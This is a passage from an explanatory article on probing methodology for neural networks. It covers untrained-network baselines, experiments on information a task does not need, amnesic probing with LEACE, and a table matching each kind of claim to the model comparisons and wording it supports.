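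For these reasons, a trained network can score below an untrained one, and this negative gain can be a real result. A gain of zero is harder to interpret. Training may have produced a loss and an equal gain that cancel out, or the probe may have tested for something the network was given from the start. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, studied a network that learns to build drug-like molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients. Linear probes read properties such as size and polarity from its activations, but did essentially as well on an untrained copy. For drug-likeness, the two scores were within 0.005 of each other.

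A S and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect the network's architecture and the atom descriptions it receives as input. The network may still have learned something from training, because it was trained to choose the next reaction and the probes tested only properties of the finished molecules.

### Information the network doesn't need

Even a large gain from training doesn't show that the network needs the property. To test this, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data that removed the need for the property. For one version of the task, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help to tell the answers apart. They compared these networks with others trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

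A probe had to tell past from present tense in new sentences, with 50% as chance. To prevent it from memorising verbs, Ravichander and colleagues put different verbs in the training and test data. These are its accuracies in per cent, for networks that began with pretrained word vectors and for networks that began with random ones:

| Encoder | Pretrained vectors: ordinary pairs | Past tense only | Random vectors: ordinary pairs | Past tense only |
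|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 61.3 | 61.4 |
| LSTM, average | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| LSTM, maximum | 81.1 | 81.0 | 61.1 | 61.5 |
| LSTM, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 63.9 | 62.9 |

Whether tense could help with the task made almost no difference. The word vectors made a large difference, so most of the information about tense came from earlier training on other text. The results were similar for whether subjects and objects were singular or plural.

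Some sentences in the past-tense data may not have been in the past tense, because an automatic parser selected them and this method agreed with existing tense labels only 89% of the time. A second experiment avoided this problem by using strings of letters. The network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and half the strings had a "c" inserted at a random later position. A probe detected the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks kept less of this information.

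These experiments show that networks encode information their tasks don't require, but they don't show that the information came from training. Wieting and Kiela's random encoders also did well on tense, so each network would have to be compared with an untrained copy to show whether learning the task had added anything.

Finding out whether a network uses a property requires changing its activations. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes the property from them and measures how much worse the network does at its own task, such as predicting a masked word. A high probe score was a poor predictor of how much the removal hurt performance.

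Removing part of an activation vector can hurt performance for reasons other than the loss of the property being studied, so amnesic probing needs its own baselines. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes the full test. A probe first confirms that the property is present. Removing the property should then hurt performance more than removing the same amount of random information, and adding the correct labels back should restore most of the performance.

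How precisely the method removes the property also matters. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a way to stop any linear probe from reading a property while changing the activations as little as possible. Removing part-of-speech information from BERT this way had only a mild effect on word prediction until layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, although linear probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers. An older method had its largest effect at layer 6, but it removed hundreds of dimensions, so much of the damage may have been unrelated to parts of speech. In their later study of words, Huo and Dunbar note that some methods for speech models may instead remove too little, because deleting the directions in which speakers vary most doesn't guarantee that all information about the speaker is gone.

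To claim that training on speech led a network to use phonemes, a researcher would have to remove phoneme information from both the target model and the non-speech model and compare the effects. Intervening on the target model alone doesn't show where the information came from.

### Models and wording for each claim

Each kind of claim calls for its own set of models, and the scores support only a fairly narrow wording:

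| Claim | Models to compare | Wording that the results can support |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | The target model, with guessing and an input baseline | "A linear probe on layer 9 labels these sounds with 91% accuracy." |
| Training made it easier to read | The target model and several untrained copies | "Training raised accuracy from 70% to 91%." |
| Training on speech matters | Several runs each on speech and non-speech, with the same architecture, objective and amount of audio | "With this objective, the speech corpus gave 9 points more than the environmental sounds." |
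| The training language matters | Models trained on two languages, each tested on both | "Each model scored higher on its own language." |
| The objective matters | The same architecture, data and labels with each objective | "On this corpus, objective A gave a higher score than objective B." |
| Objective and data each contribute | All four combinations | "Speech added 4 points with one objective and 14 with the other." |
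| The architecture makes the property learnable | Two architectures with the same training | "After the same training, architecture A scored higher than architecture B." |
| The network uses the property | The target model with the property removed, and with random information removed | "Removing the property hurt the model's own task more than removing random information did." |

For the last step in the hypothetical series, a careful report would say that, with this architecture, objective and probe, pretraining on the target language gave 91% accuracy and pretraining on another language gave 88%, so the first made 25% fewer errors. It would also give the number of training runs behind each figure, because a three-point difference between two single runs could be due to chance differences in their starting weights.
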